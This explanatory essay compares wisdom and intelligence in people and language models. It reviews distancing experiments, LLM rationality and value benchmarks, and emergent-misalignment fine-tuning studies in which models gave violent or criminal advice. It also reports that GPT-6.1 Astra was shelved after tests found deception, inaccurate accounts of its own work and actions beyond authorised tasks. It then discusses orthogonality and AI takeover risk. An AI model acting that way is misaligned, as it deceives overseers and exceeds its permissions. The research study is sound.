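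The 2014 experiments used language to create the distance. Participants thought about the betrayal either in the first person ("Why am I feeling this way?") or in the third person, using a name and "he" or "she". The table gives the share of the variance in wise reasoning that each difference accounted for:

| Participants | Other people's problems compared with one's own | Third person compared with first person, for one's own problem |
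|---|---|---|
| 104 students | 25% | Not tested |
| 120 students | 12% | 6% |
| 469 adults recruited online | 5% | 1.5% |

Both effects were much smaller in the largest sample. The third-person instruction improved reasoning about one's own problem by about 0.7 standard deviations among the 120 students, but by only about 0.3 among the 469 adults. The story also changed, from infidelity to a betrayal that suited older participants better, which may explain part of the difference. But small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

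The paper's subtitle is too strong in saying that distancing "eliminates" the gap between people's reasoning about their own and others' problems. In the largest experiment, a small gap remained, on the edge of statistical significance. When Grossmann and Kross combined their samples, they estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.98 to 1.28, which is compatible with no gap and also with a very large one.

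Adults aged 60 to 80 reasoned no more wisely about their own conflicts than those aged 20 to 40, so decades of experience apparently don't teach people to step back from their own problems. Both groups benefited about equally from thinking about them in the third person.

### Practising distance in a diary

People's wisdom varies from day to day, even without an experimenter's instructions. Progress Focused's *Everyday wisdom is not stable* (2016) describes a diary study by Grossmann and his colleagues in which 152 people reflected on problems from the previous day. Wise reasoning differed substantially between people, but also within the same person.

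Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021), in *Training for Wisdom*, tested whether practice could make people reason wisely more often. In their first study, 149 people, mostly students, agreed to keep a diary for four weeks. On days with a notable social event, such as an argument or a celebration, they described the event and their thoughts about it. Half wrote in the first person and the others in the third, so someone called Chris might write "Chris thinks" or "Chris feels". About a week before and a week after the diary, both groups wrote about a recent conflict of their own. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in scored these accounts for the four usual features of wise reasoning and for ways of resolving the conflict.

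Wise reasoning rose in the third-person group and hardly changed in the first-person group. This difference was statistically significant, and remained so when the researchers controlled for age, gender, ethnicity and fluid intelligence, which they tested before and after the training. This is the most direct evidence here that wise reasoning can improve for reasons other than intelligence.

But after four weeks, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The third-person group must have started slightly lower and finished slightly higher, and neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The group could have been partly catching up. Participants completed only about nine training sessions on average, because on many days they had no social event of the right kind.

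The second study was larger and gave a clearer result. In it, 406 people recruited online kept a diary for one week, and a third group received no instructions about pronouns. This time every group improved, perhaps because writing a diary makes people reflect, or because they had seen the task before. The group without instructions gained 0.13 points on the researchers' scale and the first-person group 0.16, so some improvement would have happened anyway. Writing in the third person roughly doubled that improvement, to 0.31 points.

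At the end, the third-person group's advantage over each of the other two groups was statistically significant but small, equivalent to a correlation of .08. This means that the average person in the third-person group reasoned more wisely than about 56% of people in either of the other groups. Grossmann and colleagues describe the effects of training as small to moderate and say that independent replication is needed before people can be confident in them. One member of the team had helped to develop the theory behind the training.

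The studies don't establish how long the benefit lasts. The researchers tested reasoning a week after the diary in the first study and one day after it in the second. The studies also don't show whether someone who learns to stand back from a quarrel with her sister will do the same in a political argument or a financial decision.

### Prompts and rational thinking

Psychologists find a similar gap between having an ability and using it when they study rational thinking. Intelligence helps people avoid belief bias mainly when they are told to judge only the logic, even though this instruction doesn't teach them any logic.

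If wisdom works the same way, prompting people to consider others' opinions should strengthen its correlation with intelligence. The standard interview would then measure both how well people can consider a problem and whether it occurs to them to consider other people's opinions. Prompting everyone to do so would leave only differences in ability, which could be closer to what IQ tests measure. Researchers could check by comparing the correlation across Staudinger and Baltes's five settings, though they would need many more than 49 people in each. A higher correlation after prompting would mean that some of the apparent separation between wisdom and intelligence comes from differences in inclination.

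Myside bias is the most interesting case, because intelligence barely reduces it. The other experiment in *Boosting wisdom* came fairly close to asking people to ignore which side they were on. Three weeks before the 2008 American election, 54 students with strong political views predicted what would happen if the candidate they opposed won. Some imagined they were citizens living in the United States, and others imagined they were citizens of Iceland living in Iceland. The Iceland group showed more humility about their predictions and afterwards described their own politics as slightly less extreme. Eight of the 25 people in that group volunteered to join a bipartisan political discussion group, compared with three of the 29 in the United States group.

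That last difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The students also didn't judge any evidence for or against their views, so the experiment doesn't show whether distance reduces myside bias. A person may become less sure of a prediction and still find fault only with the other side's arguments.

Training people out of such habits is probably harder than prompting them once. Grossmann and colleagues note that earlier cognitive training mostly targeted working memory or formal reasoning, and that researchers have struggled to make its benefits carry over to new situations. This is partly why they had participants practise on conflicts from their own lives.

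### Whether people gain an ability or use one they have

Staudinger and Joos interpret their results as showing that the experiment activated knowledge people already had. This seems the best explanation for all the quick effects, because ten minutes of imagined conversation can't give someone decades of experience, and changing a pronoun adds no information. The standard Berlin interview therefore doesn't show people at their best, even though psychologists classify it as a performance measure.

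These results are compatible with the view that wisdom is only intelligence applied to life. The experiments may change how much of their intelligence people use, as a quiet exam room does. None of the studies tested whether people draw on anything more than intelligence and general knowledge.

Even so, on this view people can have the ability and not use it. The students who reasoned poorly about an unfaithful partner were, on average, as capable as those who reasoned well about a friend's. This fits Stanovich's distinction between capacity and disposition. Considering other opinions without being told to is a disposition, and people can evidently lack it when it matters most to them. The diary training was meant to turn the prompt into a habit, but it did so only slightly. When participants could write as they liked, the third-person group used the third person in 16% of their references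 to themselves, compared with 6% in the other group.

People's disposition can change without their goals changing. Scores for wise reasoning reflect what people consider, and someone can consider an opponent's perspective in order to beat him. Julius Caesar wrote about himself in the third person, but that is no reason to think he was less ambitious. Grossmann and colleagues say that people who use the third person to promote themselves are less likely to become wiser by doing so, and they report a further experiment that supports this. If so, the benefit of the technique depends partly on what the person already wants.

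Two of their findings bear more directly on motives. After the training, people in the third-person group wrote more about resolving their conflicts, and a follow-up survey in the first study a month later showed signs that they felt warmer towards people close to them during disagreements. Someone who feels warmer towards her sister may well treat her better, but she probably wanted to get on with her sister before she started the diary, and the exercise may have helped her remember that. To find out whether training can change what people ultimately want, researchers would have to include people who start with no wish for a fair outcome and see what they do when they could gain by being unfair.

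## Tests of language models for rationality, wisdom and values

A language model is a computer program that learns from a vast collection of writing to predict how text continues, and can then answer questions in ordinary prose. Researchers can retrain one to act as if it had worse motives and then check whether its intelligence has changed, an experiment they could not run on a person. They can also give hundreds of models the same tests and correlate the scores, as psychologists do with people.

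### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

The bat and ball problem is a poor test for a language model, because the puzzle and its solution were probably in the text the model learned from. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, therefore used 150 new problems of the same three types as those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. (The camera costs 20 cents, not 40.) They compared people recruited online with a series of OpenAI's models:

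| | Correct answers | Tempting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (the davinci-003 version) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The oldest models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting, such as GPT-1's "a lot". As the models improved, they began to give the tempting wrong answer, and GPT-3 gave it more often than people did. A model has to partly understand a problem before it can make the mistake people make, so for a while greater ability made this bias worse.

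Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether the ChatGPT models did better because they usually wrote out their working. When GPT-3 was told to use algebra, its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only to 28%, because it often got the algebra wrong. ChatGPT-4 was still right 88% of the time when told to answer as briefly as possible, with no explanation. Written working evidently helped the weaker model, but the stronger one hardly needed it, much as intelligent people's first answers are often better than other people's.

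GPT-3 also improved quickly when the researchers put solved examples before a problem. On problems about how long machines take to make widgets, two examples raised its share of correct answers from 2% to 92%. However, a model can solve these problems just by repeating the time given in the question. The full set of 150 problems also used familiar tricks with new objects and prices. High scores on such problems are therefore weak evidence that a model has anything like a disposition to question its first answer.

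These models are now several generations old, and ChatGPT-4 did so well that the same problems could hardly distinguish between its successors. Later tests are broader. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) combines questionnaires, tests and games, and compares models with people on individual, interpersonal and societal rationality. But any test that borrows published questions has the same problem, which is that models may have seen them in training.

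*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows how much familiarity may matter, though it tested moral judgements rather than reasoning biases. The models' ratings of published scenarios were nearly identical to people's. When the researchers reworded the scenarios, people's ratings of the new versions correlated at only .54 with ratings of the old ones. The ratings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed much less, and the models matched people considerably less closely than before. A model that does well on a famous bias problem may likewise do worse when a small change in wording alters the right answer.

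### Confidence and accuracy

Epistemic rationality includes being no surer than the evidence warrants. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared language models' calibration with their accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Among chat models, which developers have trained further to hold conversations, calibration error had a correlation of only .20 with accuracy.

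Another common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at .96. It is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives its answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always 60% sure, and a second is right 95% of the time and always certain:

first model: .60 × .40² + .40 × .60² = .24

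second model: .95 × 0² + .05 × 1² = .05

Lower Brier scores are better, so the second model scores much better even though it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated. A researcher who used only this score could conclude that capable models judge their own knowledge well, when the score mostly reflects how much they know.

### Comparing moral reasoning in models and people

The Berlin problems and the wise reasoning tasks ask for answers in words, so a language model can take them unchanged. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports a closely related experiment on moral reasoning. Participants compared responses that people and models had written to short moral stories, and chose the better response on each of five questions. One question was which response better connected reasons to the moral features it had identified.

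The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength, much like a chess rating. The chance that participants prefer A to B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Human responses are set at a strength of 0, so a model with a strength of 0.5 would win about 62% of its comparisons with people. GPT-4o did significantly better than people on four of the five questions, and no model did significantly worse on any.

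A model that is no worse than people at moral reasoning is not necessarily wise, and the format probably helped the models. A short story contains little besides the relevant facts, so it is a poor test of whether a model would notice them among irrelevant details. Participants may also have rewarded fluent writing. This is a concern with the Berlin scores too, but a stronger one here because language models write so fluently.

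Language models have a further advantage on tests of wisdom. People reason more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own, and a model asked about a marriage is always judging someone else's. A fairer comparison would include situations where the wise course conflicts with a goal the model is pursuing.

### A general factor across models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, treating each model as if it were a person. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at .73 on average, compared with .45 to .50 in people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac cite for people.

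The comparison somewhat overstates how much more strongly test scores correlate in models than in people. Some of the models' tests had thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, so there was very little measurement error to lower the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was .63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and including it would probably have lowered the correlations further. However, even verbal subtests correlate at only .55 to .60 in people, so the narrow choice of tests doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

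The general factor in models may also have a simpler cause than the one in people. Making a model larger and training it on more text probably improves nearly all its scores at once. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at .54 with a model's number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or only achievement.

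One of the 12 tests combined questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy. It correlated at .98 with a test of health knowledge and at .99 with a test of mixed subjects, including marketing and computer security. Campbell and Fiske would have rejected it as a measure of anything distinct, as they rejected the old test of social intelligence. In language models, knowledge of ethics seems to be part of general knowledge.

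### Which value scores rise with capability

Ren and colleagues studied whether tests of safety and ethics measure anything besides capability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests, and correlated it with scores on tests meant to measure good behaviour. A higher score means better behaviour on every test in this table:

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
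|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike, for instance when awarding a scholarship | .33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | .29 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts don't settle the answer | −.37 |
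| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −.67 |

The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main American university entrance tests, also correlate at about .82. ETHICS scores are therefore about as closely related to capability as scores on two tests of the same subject are to each other. On MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference is between moral knowledge and propensities (what a model tends to do), but they warn against assuming that every test of propensities will follow this pattern.

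The sycophancy result resembles myside bias in that greater ability did not reduce the problem. More able people are no fairer to views they dislike, and in these models greater ability came with more deference to the user's view. The extra training that chat models receive is probably not the only reason, since the correlation was almost the same (−.66) in base models, which haven't had it. The models' MACHIAVELLI scores were all fairly close together, so the more capable models were only slightly worse.

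With 26 models, the 95% interval around the MACHIAVELLI correlation runs from about −.74 to −.14. Even this is too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent, like unrelated people. Ren and colleagues chose models from diverse families, but the 26 include two sizes of Llama-3, which come from the same company. If the 26 models contained only as much information as 14 independent ones, the interval would run from −.81 to .04 and include zero. Ilić and Gignac faced the same problem on a larger scale. They discarded most of their initial 3,862 models, largely because they were too similar to others.

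Models from different companies also learn from much the same text. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) examined how 39 models responded to ethically complex scenarios and found a shared core of moral reasoning, which probably reflects norms in their training text. Their agreement is therefore not equivalent to 39 people reaching the same moral view independently.

The models Ren and colleagues tested are far less capable than today's, and developers can train models not to be sycophantic, so the correlations may have changed. Correlations also can't separate the effects of capability from those of training in good behaviour, because the developers of the most capable models may also do the most to train them to behave well. Experiments that change one model's values and then measure its capability avoid this problem.

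### Changing a model's values by fine-tuning

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance.

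Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model to give bad advice on one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, made it give harmful answers on others. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Reinforcement learning produced the effect too, even though the model received only a score for each answer and never saw examples of bad ones.

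Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, provide some of the clearest evidence on whether capability survives. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code as a control. GPT-4o then scored answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly how far they were free of harmful or malicious content:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
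|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the four models trained on insecure code showed a detectable loss on MMLU, but Costa and Vicente used only 228 of its questions and could have missed a loss of a few points. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 points lower, which could be chance. MMLU includes questions on philosophy and business ethics, so the models apparently kept some knowledge of ethics, although four questions per subject are too few to check this separately.

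Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader study with eight models and 13 sets of training examples. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on subjects outside the training examples. For each kind they calculated how far fine-tuning had moved the model towards the worst possible rate:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

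A rise from 10% to 38%, for example, is a shift of .28 ÷ .90, or about .31. That was the average shift for Llama-3.3-70B, which lost only 1.7 percentage points on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift, .57, but it also lost 6.7 points on those tests, so some of its bad answers may have come from lost ability. The other six models had shifts between .00 and .24.

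Most of these models kept nearly all their measured capability but gave more confused or rambling answers. For Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers before measuring behaviour, so the remaining answers may not be typical. Giving confused answers is arguably a loss of capability that tests with short, definite answers don't detect.

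The study also suggests that misalignment, like rationality, isn't a single trait. Among pairs of fine-tuned models that scored identically on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than .20 on at least one of the eight kinds of behaviour.

#### How robust the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but found that training on insecure code caused it consistently in only two of 12 other models, both very large. They asked one of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

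In most cases, the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early prevented most of the harm. But training on bad medical advice made all 12 models worse, and stopping early helped only if the researchers gave up much of what the models were learning to do. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility to misalignment, but all their models were smaller than the two in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect.

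Other researchers doubt that harmful training content always causes the misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned a model on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and may partly reflect quirks of the training examples and of how researchers score the answers.

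These objections are strongest where the rates are low. They don't easily explain GPT-4.1's fall from 93.3 to 41.9, since the copy trained on secure code didn't fall. Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these barely shifted.

It is less clear that fine-tuning gives a model new goals. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they interpret as a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. When training on insecure code had made the model misaligned, further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. It would be odd for a final goal to disappear so easily, so the result looks more like a change in the character the model was playing.

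Costa and Vicente think the models also become worse at playing any character consistently. They had GPT-4o answer a morality questionnaire ten times in each of 100 roles, on a scale from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, its answers to the same question in the same role differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases. This happened in two cases after training on secure code and in none before fine-tuning. Such a model hardly has a stable set of bad values. The experiments still show that a model's apparent values can get much worse while most of its measured knowledge remains.

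### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly behaved badly in internal tests, although the company, unlike researchers who fine-tune models on insecure code, was not trying to produce bad behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September because the model had failed to meet its safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes internal tests that found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

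NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in other ways, for instance by giving up less often on hard tasks. The two changes may be connected, since a system that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle has more chances to get past one it should have respected. That is a guess, and neither article reports how often the model misbehaved. One model can't establish a trend, but the case shows that a developer can make a model more persistent and still get worse behaviour in other respects.

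It also illustrates the gap between writing a wise answer and acting on it. If asked whether a contractor should tell a client honestly what work he had done, such a model would almost certainly say yes. The tests OpenAI relied on measured whether the model was honest about its own work. Most of the fine-tuning studies, and the comparison of moral reasoning, scored only models' written answers to questions. Researchers could measure the gap directly by asking a model whether a contractor should open a client's private files without permission, and later giving the same model a job it could finish only by opening such files without permission.

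## What the human findings imply about whether capable AI must be wise

People who doubt that a very capable AI would be wise often argue that some highly intelligent people aren't wise, so intelligence doesn't guarantee wisdom, and a sufficiently capable AI therefore need not be wise. Each step treats intelligence and wisdom as separate in a different sense, and the psychological findings support the first claim, about people, much better than the last, about AI.

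### The argument from separability

The premise that some people are highly intelligent without being wise requires that the two words differ in meaning and that a person can have one trait without the other. If the words meant the same thing, "intelligent but unwise" would be a contradiction, but surveys of ordinary usage suggest that their meanings differ. A single clear case, such as Kaczynski, is enough to show that a person can have one trait without the other. The strength of the correlation between the traits hardly matters here, because even at .90 there would still be some highly intelligent people who were unwise.

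So intelligence doesn't guarantee wisdom at the levels people reach. Sternberg and Glück make the same point about whole societies in *The Cambridge Handbook of Wisdom*, noting that intelligence helped to produce nuclear weapons and poison gas. But perhaps intelligence guarantees wisdom only above a level that nobody has reached, just as water doesn't boil at 90 degrees but does at 100. Studies of people can't rule this out, but they also give no reason to believe it, so anyone who proposes such a threshold has to explain why crossing it would bring wisdom. The usual explanation is that a sufficiently intelligent being would examine its own goals.

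The conclusion that capable AI need not be wise requires that intelligence can exist without wisdom in a mind unlike ours. But intelligent people may be unwise for reasons that don't apply to machines. Wachtler, the judge who harassed his former mistress, presumably knew how a judge ought to behave. If he acted out of jealousy, a machine without jealousy would not go wrong in the same way. Any list of clever people who behaved foolishly is therefore weak evidence about machines. Still, lacking a cause of folly such as jealousy doesn't make a machine wise, as a pocket calculator shows.

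A high IQ also isn't the same as capability in Bostrom's sense. A student with a high IQ can make a foolish investment because she didn't stop to think, but a machine that regularly failed this way wouldn't be very capable. Kaczynski supports the argument better than the student does, because he planned effectively for years.

### Extending the human correlations to machines

It is tempting to use the correlations to predict how wise a very intelligent being would be. If both traits are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the relation is a straight line, the prediction is simple:

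expected score on the other trait = *r* × intelligence score

The table is for a person with an IQ of 160, which is four standard deviations above average. About one person in 30,000 scores that high. The table uses the average correlation between intelligence and performance measures of wisdom (.15), and the correlation between general intelligence and rationality in the latent-variable study (.54). The last column assumes that the scores follow bell curves.

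| | *r* | Expected score, in standard deviations above average | The same score on a scale like IQ | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom | .15 | 0.60 | 109 | 27% |
| Rationality | .54 | 2.16 | 132 | 0.5% |

By this calculation, a person of extraordinary intelligence would probably be very rational but only a little wiser than average. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the .54 correlation excludes most measurement error and the .15 correlation doesn't. With a corrected correlation of .18, the expected wisdom score would be 0.72.

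Even for people, these predictions go beyond the data. The study that tested whether wisdom requires a minimum of intelligence had 298 participants, and we would expect only about one in a hundred samples of that size to include anyone with an IQ of 160. A line that fits the middle of a range can be badly wrong outside it. For example, a five-year-old who is 110 cm tall and grows 6 cm a year would be 3.2 metres tall at 40 if that rate continued.

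The IQ scale isn't meaningful for machines. If intelligence and wisdom correlate at .15, predicting a wisdom score four standard deviations above average would require an intelligence score 27 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of about 500. But IQ ranks people against one another, and the most intelligent of eight billion people would score only about 195, so an IQ of 500 has no meaning.

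More fundamentally, differences between people don't show what happens when one mind changes. Experienced typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy correlate positively across typists. But a typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. Similarly, intelligent people might be slightly wiser on average even if making a particular mind more intelligent left it no wiser, or made it less wise.

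Correlations also barely show the effects of traits that nearly everyone shares. Nearly everyone has two lungs, so the number of lungs barely correlates with running speed, yet nobody can run without lungs. Wisdom may require concern for other people in the same way. Almost everyone who has taken a wisdom test grew up among people, depends on them and cares what they think. Bostrom makes a similar point about the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different to us although their brains were nearly identical. He thinks all human minds form a small cluster among the minds that could exist. If wisdom in people comes from intelligence working on motives that nearly all of them have, a machine without those motives could depart completely from the human pattern.

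The weak positive correlation between intelligence and wisdom in humans doesn't show that an intelligent machine would lack wisdom, or that it would have any. Among the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the more capable ones did better on some tests of values and worse on others.

### The orthogonality thesis in full

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. He writes that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He bases this on the claim that a search for the best plan can serve any goal, not on correlations between human traits. A chess program that looks for winning moves could look for losing ones just as efficiently if a programmer reversed its scoring.

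He allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold complicated goals in its memory. An agent that couldn't use a goal in making decisions wouldn't really have that goal. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions rules out an intelligent agent with pointless or harmful goals.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about ethics and have no desire to act on them. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. If some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might still have other desires strong enough to outweigh them, or become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Its workings might also be so unlike ours that it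 had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom gives a similar answer to philosophers who think that any fully rational being would understand what is right and act on it. A machine could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever else they require for full rationality, and it would be just as powerful. Defining "intelligent" to exclude such a machine wouldn't make it any safer.

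He concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would have the values people associate with wisdom, such as humility, benevolence and a lack of greed. He accepts that developers might build one with these values, but thinks it would probably be easier to build one that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi.

### Whether a capable AI would examine its goals

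The most developed challenge comes from the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. In their reconstruction, the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

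Müller and Cannon argue that the case for AI escaping human control is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between its premises. When people imagine such an AI, they imagine general intelligence, much like ours but greater. (Here "general intelligence" means an ability of broad scope, not the statistical factor that psychologists call *g*.) The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Using one meaning throughout doesn't help, they argue, because a purely instrumental intelligence might not be dangerous enough, and a general intelligence would be able to reflect on its goals and revise them.

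Müller and Cannon develop this with a chess computer described by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Its only instruction is to play as well as possible. It works out that more computing power would help, that it can't play if someone switches it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would be the safest course. To reach these conclusions, it has to think beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop there, since a machine that can realise it needs electricity should also be able to realise that some things matter more than chess. They compare a foot soldier, who finds the best way to follow an order, with a general, who can see that it is better to lose one battle to win the war.

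The comparison with the general supports Bostrom's view more than theirs. She gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, so she changes an intermediate goal and keeps her final one. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change intermediate goals all the time. He argues that they would usually protect their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. If the machine that makes titanium cubes considered caring about people instead, it would have to judge the change by the values it already had, and it would decline because it would expect the change to result in fewer cubes.

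The orthogonality thesis also doesn't require a machine to be incapable of certain thoughts, since the cube-making machine could understand ethics and not act on it. Müller and Cannon anticipate this kind of reply, that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation, and accept that it might be true. But they think it needs its own argument, and they doubt that an AI with no motivation would threaten anyone. That doubt doesn't apply to the cube-making machine, which is strongly motivated, but only to make cubes.

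Their strongest evidence is that people do revise their goals. Someone brought up to think that counting grains of sand was the purpose of life could come to doubt it. But people have many goals, and they use some of them to criticise the others. A sand-counter who also enjoyed company might notice how lonely the work was. A machine with only one goal would have no other goal to judge it by.

A language model that has learned from the writing of millions of people probably doesn't have a single final goal. If it has something like a mixture of goals, it could revise some in light of others, so Müller and Cannon's case is stronger for this kind of machine than for the imaginary ones in Bostrom's examples. Bostrom also recognises that agents sometimes have reasons to change their final goals. For example, a person may decide to have a child knowing that this will change what she cares about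 most, and an agent might have the goal of becoming compassionate.

Human psychology offers some indirect evidence on whether intelligence leads people to question their commitments. Myside bias is hardly any weaker in more intelligent people, so they seem no more inclined to use their abilities to challenge their own opinions. Stanovich also distinguishes the ability to evaluate one's desires from the motive to do so. Opinions aren't goals, and a much more intelligent being could differ from any human, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that reflection comes automatically with ability.

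Reflection might also lead an AI to conclusions people wouldn't welcome. Müller and Cannon say that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligent being might accept them. They don't endorse this conclusion. They also warn that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They claim only that one argument for extinction risk fails, which is much weaker than claiming that capable AI would be wise.

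### Capable machines without wise metacognition

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI has become much more intelligent without becoming correspondingly wise. The team, which includes Grossmann and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, thinks of wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, perhaps because the values involved have no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because the situation is unprecedented.

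People use rules of thumb, stories and analogies for such problems, and these often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice, for example. A wise person therefore needs metacognition to choose between them. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist recognises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his experience applies to this unusual case, and accepts his view. A less wise doctor with the same medical knowledge might have trusted her own judgement.

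Language models can monitor themselves to some extent, for instance by judging whether a step in an easy mathematical problem was right. But according to Johnson and colleagues, they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they judge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence poorly. Most of the studies behind this claim date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since. However, GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly tends to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking, which suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared.

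The paper's explanation is that developers mostly train models on their answers rather than on the reasoning that produced them. A model could learn to give the same answers as a wise person without learning how to choose between strategies, much as a student could memorise a doctor's past decisions. It might then do well on familiar cases but badly on new ones.

A system that doesn't know its own limits will fail at long, complicated tasks, so developers have strong commercial reasons to correct this, and metacognition may become part of being capable. This is a good argument for expecting capable AI to be wise, but it applies mainly to skills with a clear standard of success, such as checking a calculation or judging whether one remembers something correctly. In the 2026 journal version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues distinguish these skills from what they call perspectival metacognition,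 which means coordinating several points of view on a problem where values conflict. Success at this is usually hard to score and therefore hard to reward, so commercial pressure should improve it much more slowly.

Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that metacognition is only part of wisdom, and that most theories include concern for others. They suggest that capability might lead to such concern too, because even a selfish person may do best by serving the common good when they deal with the same partners repeatedly or have a reputation to protect.

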